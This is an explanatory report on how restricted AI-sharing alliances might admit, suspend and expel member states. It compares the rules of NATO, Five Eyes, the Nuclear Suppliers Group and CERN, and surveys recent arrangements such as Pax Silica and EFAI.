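# Membership, suspension and expulsion rules for restricted AI alliances

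## What is a restricted AI alliance, and what do its members share?

A restricted AI alliance is a group of states that share advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with each other and withhold it from outsiders. Members may share AI models, the research behind them, or the computing power needed to build and run them. States have long shared intelligence, fighter aircraft and other sensitive things this way, and much of the thinking about AI alliances draws on those cases.

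Any such group has to decide whom to admit and what to do about a member that changes after joining. An elected government can weaken the courts, the press and the elections that brought it to power, a process political scientists call democratic backsliding. Its allies may by then have given powerful technology to a government they would no longer admit. Their options depend partly on the treaty and even more on what they shared, because some things are easy to take back and others are nearly impossible to recover.

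### Hosted access, weights and know-how

An AI model that writes text or computer code consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Before training, the weights are random. Engineers then feed the program passages of text with the next word hidden. The program guesses the word, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of words and months of training on tens of thousands of specialised chips, the weights encode grammar, chemistry, programming and much else. Developers usually then train the model further on worked examples and graded tasks, which adjusts the weights again.

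*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), a paper by a Cambridge researcher that dates from September 2024, put the cost of one frontier training run (a run that produces a leading-edge model) at $10 million to $100 million. That counts only the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up. With the full cost of the hardware included, the figure was closer to $1 billion. Based on past trends, Belfield expected runs to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade.

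Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, retrain it for purposes its maker forbids, and make more copies. The maker cannot shut a copy down remotely, because it runs without any connection to the maker's computers.

Most users have hosted access, which means the model's weights stay on its owner's servers and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The owner can log requests, refuse some of them and limit how many each user makes. The owner can also end access immediately by closing an account or blocking all requests from a country. Users keep the answers they have already received, so a defence ministry that used a model to find security holes in a rival's software would still have the list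 after its account was closed.

States can also share research or know-how, meaning training methods, ways to get more work out of each chip, records of failed experiments, and the engineers who understand all of this. A partner with enough know-how can build its own model. Nobody can revoke know-how, since it is in people's heads and files, but it becomes outdated. A state that loses contact with its partners' laboratories keeps what it has learned but learns nothing further from them. A copied set of weights also becomes outdated.

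The same distinction applies to computing power. If the chips are in a partner's data centre, the partner can cut a member off as easily as it can end hosted access. If the partner has shipped the chips abroad, it has lost most of its control over them, although the new owner can't copy a chip the way it can copy a file.

An alliance can offer different things to different partners. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a joint project that would do this. The project's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, while outside states that agreed to stop training frontier models would get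 cheap, restricted access to hosted models.

### Losing membership and losing access

Suspension takes away some or all of a member's rights for a time, such as its vote or its seat at meetings, without ending its membership. Expulsion ends a state's membership against its will. Withdrawal is a member's own decision to leave. Revocation ends a state's ability to use technology already shared with it, whether or not the state remains a member.

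An invented example shows that membership in an alliance and access to a model don't always go together. Suppose that Arden, Brisia, Corvia and Dell form an alliance. A company in Arden hosts a strong model, and all four governments use it through accounts on Arden's servers. Arden has also given Brisia a copy of the weights, because Brisia's navy wants the model on ships that spend weeks without a connection. Then Corvia's government cancels an election. Under the treaty, the other three must all agree before they can suspend a member, and Dell refuses. Arden closes Corvia's accounts anyway. Corvia still votes, pays its dues and sends a delegation to every meeting, but it can't use the model. A year later, Brisia quarrels with the others about money and withdraws under the treaty's procedure, but it keeps running the model on its ships.

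Arden needed no vote to cut off Corvia, but expelling Brisia would have changed nothing at sea. Arden could demand that Brisia delete the file, but if Brisia said it had, Arden would have a hard time checking.

In practice, the host is usually a company, so a government that wants to give or refuse access has to work through the firm that owns the model. The United States was already doing so by the summer of 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

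### Why states would keep others out

The clearest reason to limit membership is the risk of theft. A stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, so one careless member can end the whole alliance's exclusive control of it. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights on five levels. A developer at level three could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee, but keeping out a capable state takes level four or five. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level three, though defences may have improved since. Forethought lists the larger number of actors as a drawback of a multinational project because it could make the weights harder to secure.

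States also want a lead over rivals. Forethought values a lead mainly for the time it would give. A coalition well ahead of everyone else could slow down, or pause for a few months, during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Belfield likewise expects a clear lead to leave more time for testing and security. The argument holds only if the states left outside don't speed up in response. Forethought concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a project under the United Nations to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. Belfield thinks an allied project would alarm rivals less than a purely American one, and ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including peacefulness, but last on feasibility, which is a large concession. These ranks are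 one researcher's judgement.

A closed group gives smaller states bargaining power. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), but together they can keep some choice over technology. They have resources to trade. The Dutch firm ASML makes machines that chip factories can't do without, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips. Belfield suggests that if Washington shut out its allies, they could combine these resources with British and Canadian researchers in a project of their own. But East Asian allies, as Belfield says, depend on the United States for their defence against China, which weakens the plan. The threat of a separate project may still get the allies into an American-led one, which they would prefer.

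The remaining motive is shared values. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early version of this case, drawing on sources from 2019. It urged the United States to pool resources with like-minded countries, stop sensitive technology from leaking, and resist the use of AI for censorship and surveillance. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one democracy, because each member will demand safeguards against the others. It also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in the group probably won't. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that members stay democratic and that the typical member's views affect decisions. Under Forethought's own plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone.

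Governments tend to talk about trust more than democracy. At a summit in June, US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that critical technologies must remain with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). In November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signers include Britain, Japan and Australia, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. A group can therefore be highly selective without selecting for democracy, and one that wants its members to remain democratic has to write that into its rules.

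### Why they would share at all

A state with the best models gives something up by sharing them, so it needs a reason. Money is the obvious one. Belfield estimated that the computing cluster for a frontier run costs about ten times as much as the run, and Forethought, extending current trends, has the largest single run costing $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Several treasuries could carry that more easily than one. There is a precedent in the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led combat aircraft programme, which sorted its partners into three tiers. A partner's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how soon it got its aircraft. (Belfield, who offers the comparison, also notes the programme's notorious delays and overruns.)

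Cost-sharing is probably a weaker argument for Washington than it looks. American companies have been paying for frontier AI themselves, and Belfield acknowledges that investors were already willing to put in tens of billions of dollars. Forethought thinks cost would matter most if American leaders saw AI as roughly as important as electricity, and that they would accept far higher costs if they expected an intelligence explosion.

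Chips and talent are stronger reasons for an alliance, because money can't quickly replace them. The chip supply chain includes firms in South Korea and Japan as well as ASML and TSMC. Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful and fairly cheap energy for data centres. Forethought points out that foreign researchers might grow uneasy about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant, and that a joint project could keep them involved.

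Another consideration is legitimacy, the degree to which people accept a decision as fairly made. Belfield argues that a project under several accountable governments would have more legitimacy than one run by a company or a single state, since allies who pay will insist on consultation and their parliaments will debate the spending. By contrast, President Roosevelt's government hid from Congress the funding for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. But Belfield also expects the US government to make the final decisions in an allied project. Forethought admits that its list of nine founding states is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and claims only that nine governments are better than one.

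Self-defence gives allies a more urgent reason to want access. The newest models find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists, so a country without them may not discover flaws in its own networks until an attacker exploits them. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, such a deal would let those partners build stronger defences against rivals such as China.

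### Where things stand in December 2026

No group of states jointly owns a frontier model. Only partial arrangements exist, most of them less than a year old.

The largest such alliance is Pax Silica, an American-led coalition concerned with minerals, energy, chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven countries at its launch in December 2025 and 25 signatories to its declaration by August 2026. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics complain it binds nobody. It covers the materials and machinery behind AI, not joint ownership of models.

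Access to the models themselves is granted ally by ally. Before NATO's July summit, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the most capable models for cyber operations. Only a few countries, including Britain, could at first run evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then changed its mind. Arrangements like these have no formal members to suspend or expel. The host can only revoke access, and it decides when to do so.

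European governments have started to pool their own know-how. In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in an international AI defence centre. The centre will share best practices and develop practical solutions, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026).

The most recent step came on December 2, when seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, says that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more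 than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private backers have promised €800 million over five years. Belfield estimates that a single frontier run cost about €1 billion in 2024, including hardware, so EFAI won't rival the American companies on that budget. EFAI is meant to be a non-profit laboratory for open research, so it would count as a restricted alliance only if its members later decided to keep its work to themselves.

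A treaty body that owns frontier models on its members' behalf remains a proposal. Forethought has drafted treaty text modelled on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* cites Intelsat as proof that allies can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. No government has taken up the draft. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished and says the group has no current plans to continue it.

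## How do NATO, Five Eyes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and CERN admit and remove members?

Anyone drafting rules for an AI alliance has to borrow from organizations built for other purposes. NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries. Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear exports. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share expensive machines, and people who want a joint AI laboratory often take it as their model.

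In all four groups, one member's objection can keep a candidate out. Only CERN's founders wrote a rule for removing a member, and it applies to members that fail to meet obligations such as paying dues.

### NATO

Twelve states signed NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* in April 1949. Under Article 10, the members may by unanimous agreement invite any other European state that can further the treaty's principles and add to the security of the North Atlantic area. Japan and Australia cannot be invited because they are not European. A candidate makes its interest known rather than formally applying, and the members decide whether to invite it.

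After the invitation, every existing member must ratify an accession protocol, a short treaty, which gives each of them another chance to refuse. Ratification usually requires a vote in parliament, so a parliament can hold up a candidate that its own government has already accepted.

The treaty has no trial stage, but since 1999 NATO has run one called the Membership Action Plan, in which officials review a candidate's politics, budget, armed forces, laws and handling of secrets every year. Completing the plan doesn't guarantee an invitation. North Macedonia entered it in 1999 but joined NATO only in 2020, after changing its name, because Greece, which has a region called Macedonia, had refused to accept a neighbour of the same name. Finland and Sweden, whose forces had trained with NATO's for years, skipped the plan.

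Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Turkey objected that they sheltered people it regarded as terrorists, chiefly Kurdish militants. In June the two countries signed a memorandum agreeing to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests and to have no arms embargo on Turkey. Finland joined in April 2023. Sweden, which also tightened its terrorism laws, had to wait until January 2024 for the Turkish parliament's approval. Within days the US State Department approved the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey for about $23 billion. Hungary's parliament waited another month and approved Sweden's membership three days after Sweden agreed to sell Hungary four more Swedish-made fighters.

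Sweden joined NATO in March 2024. *Turkey Humiliated NATO; If NATO Can’t Expel It, Here’s Plan B*, a Middle East Forum commentary hostile to the Turkish government, counts a 22-month delay and calls it blackmail, a loaded word for bargaining that the treaty permits. Nobody doubted that Sweden was a well-armed democracy, so the allies learned nothing useful about it from the delay. The United States, which wanted Sweden in, made some of the concessions. A member of an AI alliance with the same veto over new members could hold out for chips or for access to a better model.

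Leaving is simpler, since Article 13 lets a member withdraw one year after giving notice to the US government, which keeps the treaty's official documents. No member has ever done so, according to DCU's *Can Trump really pull the US out of NATO?* In July 2026, *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, from the Polish research institute PISM, judged an American departure unlikely, partly because of an unresolved dispute over who in Washington can end a treaty. A member that gives notice keeps its seat during that year, and the treaty doesn't limit what information it may see. France in 1966 and Greece in 1974 pulled their forces out of NATO's joint military command but remained parties to the treaty, and both later rejoined the command.

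The North Atlantic Treaty has no clause on suspension or expulsion. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, recounts in Just Security's *Can Turkey be Expelled from NATO?* that Canada proposed in December 1948 that NATO's council should be able to suspend or expel a member, for instance after a communist takeover. The other negotiators didn't want to start an argument about how the council would vote, and the proposal was dropped. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators in 1949 that such a clause would suggest that "you are rather doubtful about them before you start". He thought the preamble, with its references to democracy, would give the allies a basis for parting from a member that changed. He also expected a country that turned communist to leave of its own accord.

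#### The argument over material breach

Some lawyers think the allies could remove a member anyway, using the general law of treaties. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state commits a "material breach" if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The other parties may then unanimously agree to suspend or terminate the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A state specially affected by the breach can also suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. Turkey and the United States never joined the Convention, but Article 60 largely reflects customary law, which also binds states outside the Convention.

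Sari argued in October 2019, as Turkish troops moved into northern Syria, that democracy is part of the North Atlantic Treaty's object and purpose. In the preamble, the members are determined to safeguard freedom founded on "democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law", and in Article 2 they undertake to strengthen their free institutions. The statements of 1948 and 1949 indicate that the founders meant these words seriously. On this reading, a member that violated democracy in a systematic and egregious way would commit a material breach. The other members could then suspend it or end its membership, and its own vote wouldn't count.

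Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties exists partly for treaties with no suspension or expulsion clause, so the lack of one in the North Atlantic Treaty doesn't settle whether a member can be removed. That lack is the usual objection, and Murray (2026), in *Can a country ever be suspended from NATO?*, concludes from it that suspension is legally impossible. The objection would hold only if the founders left the clause out in order to rule out expulsion. Rouven Diekjobst, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, finds in Völkerrechtsblog's *Legal Consequences of a Potential US Attack on Greenland* (2026) that they mostly wanted to show unity. Diekjobst adds that the International Court of Justice generally presumes a right to terminate a treaty for breach even where the text doesn't mention one. Mańko (2023), in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*,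 a briefing for the European Parliament, is more guarded and attributes the claim that Article 60 permits expulsion to "some experts".

The case is much weaker when the alleged breach is a loss of democracy. A preamble states aims, and lawyers don't usually treat it as a source of duties. Article 2 is binding, but it only commits members to "contribute toward" friendly relations by strengthening their institutions, and it sets no minimum standard that a court or council could apply.

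NATO's record also counts against Sari's reading. Portugal was a founding member in 1949 under the dictator António Salazar, despite Canada's misgivings, because the allies wanted it for strategic reasons. It kept its seat throughout the dictatorship, which lasted until 1974. Greece kept its seat under the army colonels who ruled from 1967 to 1974, and Turkey kept its seat after military coups in 1960 and 1980. Spain, by contrast, joined only in 1982, after its dictatorship had ended. Under the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation, the later practice of a treaty's members helps to show what it means. If decades of dictatorship didn't breach the treaty, packing a few courts is very unlikely to.

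Sari quotes the analyst Jorge Benitez, who observed that NATO's leaders tend to "wait out the misbehaving national leaders". This worked in Portugal and Greece, in the sense that elections returned. But allies that wait may lose their legal case. Under Article 45 of the Convention, a state can no longer invoke a breach if it knew the facts and its conduct showed that it accepted the treaty as still in force. Democratic backsliding usually takes years, and allies that spend those years holding exercises and signing summit declarations with the government in question have arguably accepted that the treaty remains in force.

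All the other NATO members, currently 31, would also have to agree to an expulsion, and they have many reasons to refuse. In *Married for Life?* (2019), Blaha accepted that Turkey's crackdowns on protest and its questionable elections could amount to a material breach, but still advised against expulsion. Turkey has NATO's second-largest armed forces and hosts an important air base at Incirlik, and Blaha thought the allies would have more influence over it as a member than as a possible partner of Russia.

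#### Spain and Greenland

In October 2025 President Trump suggested expelling Spain from NATO for spending too little on defence. In April 2026 an internal Pentagon email listed Spain's suspension among possible punishments for allies that had not supported the American war against Iran (Muller, 2026, *Spain responds to reported US plans to punish NATO allies*). Spain had refused to let American aircraft use its bases or airspace for the attack. NATO officials pointed out that the treaty has no provision for suspending or expelling members, and a German government spokesperson said Spain's membership wasn't in question. Article 60 would not have helped Washington either. As Murray explains, members have no duty to support a war that an ally starts outside the treaty area, so Spain had breached nothing.

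By then, lawyers had started asking whether the allies could expel the United States. In January 2026 American officials were talking openly of taking Greenland from Denmark by force. Diekjobst concluded that if the United States did so, the other members could unanimously suspend its voting rights or expel it. Just Security's *The North Atlantic Treaty and a U.S. Attack on Denmark* treats even the threat as a material breach. The legal argument here is strong because Article 1 commits members to refrain from the threat or use of force. An invasion is also easier to recognise and date than the slow weakening of courts and newspapers.

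Allies can exclude a difficult member from some activities without expelling it. The New York Sun's *NATO has an authoritarian dilemma as Turkey turns inward* quotes an analyst who suggested withholding intelligence from Turkey and excluding it from operations, but doubted that anyone would do so while Russia was the greater worry. Governments have cut off Portugal and Turkey from particular secrets or weapons without ending their membership.

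### Five Eyes

Five Eyes began as an arrangement between intelligence agencies. In March 1946 British and American officials signed the British–US Communication Intelligence Agreement, now known as UKUSA, and agreed to share nearly everything they learned by intercepting other countries' messages. Both governments kept the text secret until 2010.

The signals intelligence agreement behind Five Eyes has no article on admission, but it does have a rule about outsiders, which it calls third parties. Neither side could deal with a third party on signals intelligence without the other's consent. Neither could reveal to a third party that the agreement existed, so an outside state could hardly apply to join.

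Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined Five Eyes through their ties to Britain. The 1946 agreement treated them as neither parties nor third parties. The United States could make arrangements with Canada after hearing Britain's views, but with the other two only through Britain or with its approval. Canada signed its own agreement with the United States in 1949. A revision in the mid-1950s named all three as collaborating countries, and the group has not grown since. None of them went through a trial stage, though they had worked on enemy codes with the British and Americans during the war, and they had to accept the same security rules. The agreement does not require partners to be democracies.

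Many more countries cooperate with the group from outside. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, calls its four closest partners second parties. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed about thirty third parties as well, including Germany and France. Each has its own deal with the NSA. A country might, for example, offer access to a cable that crosses its territory in return for equipment or reports on subjects it cares about. The five partners generally don't spy on one another, but the leaked documents show that the NSA could spy on most third parties and often did. After reports that the Americans had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany asked for an agreement ruling out such spying, but the US government refused.

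Either original party could end the whole agreement by giving notice if it thought that would better serve its interests. The text has no provision for suspending one partner. In practice, partners hardly need one, because under originator control, whoever supplies a piece of information decides who else may see it. In the 1980s, for example, the United States reduced the intelligence it gave New Zealand without removing the country from the group.

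In February 2025, newspapers reported that Peter Navarro, an adviser to President Trump, wanted Canada removed from Five Eyes, which Navarro denied. Five Eyes has no procedure for expelling a member. The United States could have stopped sending its own reports to Canada and forbidden Britain, Australia and New Zealand to pass them on, but it couldn't have stopped those three from sharing their own material. Hosted access to AI models works in much the same way, since a country can cut off access to the models it hosts but not to those hosted by others.

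### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on common conditions for their sales, called the Guidelines. Since 1992 these have included full-scope safeguards, meaning that a buyer that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state has to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors.

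The Nuclear Suppliers Group is not based on a treaty, so it avoids the word "member" and lists 48 "participating governments". A government applies to the group's chair, who collects information about its export laws and circulates a recommendation. Under rules quoted in *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, published by the Indian defence research institute IDSA, the chair may issue an invitation only if all participating governments have accepted the request in writing. The new participant then formally accepts the group's Guidelines through an exchange of notes. The group has no probationary period, but applicants normally follow the Guidelines before they are admitted, which gives the other governments some record to assess.

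The participants adopted this procedure at a meeting in Aspen in 2001, along with a published list of factors. They consider whether the applicant can supply nuclear items, follows the Guidelines, has enforceable export controls in its own law, supports efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and complies fully with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or a similar agreement. The list doesn't include the applicant's form of government, and China joined in 2004.

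The Nuclear Suppliers Group's membership criteria are only factors to consider, so India can be considered even though it has never signed the NPT. According to The Hindu's *It is sure India will place more facilities under IAEA safeguards*, a confidential American paper argued that candidates needn't meet every criterion and that the participants could decide by consensus to admit India.

By then India already had much of what it wanted. In 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group had exempted it from the full-scope safeguards rule, so that participants could sell it reactors and fuel for its civilian programme. Participants must tell one another about the transfers they approve, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. India can therefore buy from them, but it has no vote on the rules that govern the trade.

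The United States announced its support for India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2010. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American research institute, some participants wanted to decide the matter without India's supporters putting pressure on their bilateral relations. India's bid failed in 2016 because China opposed it. Pakistan also wanted to join, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) explains that India, once admitted, could have blocked Pakistan forever. A former chair of the group therefore tried to get India to promise in advance not to do so. Any group with a consensus rule will face this problem, because two rivals both have reason to join first, and members have to consider how admitting one candidate would affect later ones.

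The Nuclear Suppliers Group's published rules contain no way to suspend or remove a participant. Russia has belonged from the start and is still a participant, although in 2022 it invaded Ukraine, another participant, and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe. Because the group makes all decisions by consensus, Russia could block any move against itself.

The other members might not want to remove Russia even if they could. Russia exports more reactors than anyone else, and outside the group it would have less reason to respect the Guidelines. PISM's *Prospects for Russia's Exclusion from International Structures* (2022) warned more generally that Russia might treat the loss of membership in international bodies as release from its obligations. The remaining option is to carry on meeting without the unwanted participant, as the other G8 leaders did in 2014 when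 they began meeting as the G7 without Russia. An informal group can do this more easily than a treaty body, but a suppliers' group that re-formed without Russia might well lose China too.

### CERN

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, so it isn't a restricted alliance. Members gain the use of its machines, a say in what to build, and contracts for their companies.

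A state that wants to join CERN notifies the president of its Council, who must tell the members at least three months before the Council discusses the request. All of them must agree. The new member takes part in at least one of the laboratory's basic programmes. It also makes a special payment towards equipment already bought, which reduces the other members' contributions. An AI alliance that had spent billions on data centres might want a similar entrance fee.

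The CERN Convention refers to cooperation among European states, but its article on admission sets no geographical limit, and Israel became a member in 2014. CERN has also added a trial stage that is not in the Convention. Since 2010, a state seeking full membership has normally spent at least two years as an associate member, paying reduced dues and having no vote in the Council. Estonia became an associate in 2021 and a full member in 2024, while Slovenia took eight years to move from associate to full membership. Associate status can also be permanent, as it may prove to be for the current associates India and Pakistan.

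A member automatically loses its vote once it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined. If the failure to pay was beyond the member's control, the Council can, by a two-thirds majority of all members, let it keep voting.

Withdrawal from CERN takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a state gives notice, so a government that gave notice in March 2027 would remain a member and owe dues until the end of 2028. Spain left in 1969, mainly over the cost, and rejoined in 1983.

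Under Article XIII of the CERN Convention, the Council can vote to expel a member that fails to fulfil its obligations. Expulsion requires a two-thirds majority of all member states. CERN had 25 members after Slovenia joined in 2025, so 17 would have to vote in favour. The accused state keeps its vote and counts towards the total, but a single ally can't block its expulsion, as one could in NATO or the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

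CERN's members must pay their dues, take part in a programme, help scientists and information move between countries, and not pressure CERN's staff. They do not have to be democracies. Communist Yugoslavia was a founding member, and Spain joined in 1961 under the dictator Francisco Franco. Article XIII gives the Council no grounds to expel a member that abolishes elections but still meets its obligations.

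CERN's treatment of Russia is sometimes cited as proof that a scientific body can deal firmly with a state that misbehaves, but Russia was an observer, not a member. The Council suspended its observer status in March 2022, which Chatham House, discussing a possible "CERN for AI", presents as a protection against the actions of individual states. Russia also had a fixed-term cooperation agreement that gave its scientists a place in the laboratory's experiments. The Council decided not to renew the agreement, and it expired on 30 November 2024, ending the work of several hundred scientists from Russian institutions. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow.

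The Council didn't have to show that Russia had broken a CERN rule. If Russia had been a full member, the other states would have had to name an obligation under the Convention that it had failed to meet, and invading a neighbour doesn't obviously breach one. An AI alliance could similarly grant access for two or three years at a time. A state that stopped being a democracy would then lose access when its term ended, unless the other members renewed it.

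### Consensus in larger groups

Under a consensus rule, admission becomes harder as a group grows. As a rough illustration, suppose each member independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a given candidate. The chance that all *n* members accept is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.83 for the nine members of Forethought's proposed coalition, 0.52 for NATO's 32 and 0.38 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 48.

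But governments don't decide independently. They talk beforehand, and many follow their neighbours or a large ally. If NATO's 32 members formed eight blocs of four, with the members of each bloc always voting alike, the candidate's chance of admission would rise from 0.52 to 0.85. A government with no strong view of its own will also rarely want to object alone.

Members also differ in how likely they are to object to a particular candidate. Greece cared far more about North Macedonia's name than Norway did. If one member of the group of 48 has a 90% chance of objecting and the rest stay at 2%, the candidate's chance of admission falls from 0.38 to 0.04. India faces roughly this problem in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. One determined rival lowers a candidate's chances more than dozens of mildly doubtful members do, so an alliance should worry less about its size than about whether it has already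 admitted a rival of a future candidate.

The 2% is not fixed either. Turkey and Hungary benefited from Sweden's accession, so other members have more reason to object next time. Groups also find ways around a veto. According to the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel*, three allies blocked military planning in February 2003 to defend Turkey against a possible Iraqi attack. The secretary general got the plans through by moving the decision to a committee where France, one of the three, had no seat. NATO's treaty requires unanimity for invitations but has no general voting rule for the council, so the council's consensus rule rests on habit.

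The same calculation applies to removal under Article 60. If each of the other 31 NATO members independently had a 95% chance of supporting an expulsion, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 20%. If only two-thirds had to agree, expulsion would be almost certain. That is a good argument for a two-thirds rule when the member really has become a dictatorship. The rule is less attractive to Spain, since a powerful ally might gather two-thirds of the votes against a country that has merely refused to join a war.

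The table compares the rules of the four bodies.

| | NATO | Five Eyes | Nuclear Suppliers Group | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Treaty, 1949 | Agency agreement, 1946 | Guidelines, no treaty | Convention, 1953 |
| Who may join | European states, by invitation | No procedure | Governments judged on published factors | Any state the Council accepts |
| Vote to admit | All members, then each ratifies | Agreement of existing partners | All participants, in writing | All members |
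| Trial stage | Membership Action Plan, optional | None | None | Associate membership |
| Suspension | No clause | No clause | No rule | Loss of vote for arrears |
| Expulsion | No clause; disputed route through Article 60 | No clause | No rule | Two-thirds of all members, for unmet obligations |
| Withdrawal | One year's notice | Either original party may end the agreement by notice | No published procedure | End of the financial year after notice |
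| Democracy in the text | Preamble and Article 2 | No | No | No |

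## Who gets into AI alliances, existing and proposed?

The AI groups that governments have set up since 2020 admit countries faster than NATO or CERN do, partly because they promise their members less. Most choose members based on what a country can supply or whether it will endorse shared principles. Proposals for a joint AI project have more careful admission criteria, but include little on how to handle a member that changes after joining.

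### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on the AI supply chain, started in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists seven signers: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel. Other governments attended without signing. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the participants, and Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, as guests. The declaration doesn't mention guests, so the hosts presumably decide what guests may see or do.

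The declaration is about a page of shared beliefs and intentions. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, quotes a description of it as "not legally binding". The signers "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies behind AI, but they don't define a trusted partner or mention democracy, elections or human rights. Neither the Australian text nor the nearly identical *Pax Silica Declaration* that Lithuania's government has published has rules on joining, leaving, suspension or expulsion, so a signer that lost interest could stop sending people to meetings.

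NE Global printed a stricter wording that the Australian and Lithuanian copies don't contain. In it, the signers seek to build only networks free from the control of countries or entities "of concern". That might have given the other members grounds to exclude one that bought Chinese telecoms equipment.

By late January 2026, Qatar and the UAE had become the eighth and ninth signers of Pax Silica, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India signed in February. Ten more countries signed in one week of June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature that same week. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", as IANS's *US launches Pax Silica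 AI partnership* (2026) reported. ITIF counts 35 countries behind a separate statement on AI opportunity that favours growth over strict regulation.

Signing Pax Silica doesn't guarantee a country any chips. Before the EU joined, its member states wanted to know how Washington would govern the group. Agence Europe reported that the Commission was relying on an August 2025 joint statement for access to advanced semiconductors and planned to ask the United States to confirm that no export restrictions would apply. If a member has to secure its chips through a separate deal, it could lose its access by losing that deal.

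On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, including the seven original signers as well as India, Qatar and the UAE. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to security, and called for stronger enforcement of their national rules against undue foreign access.

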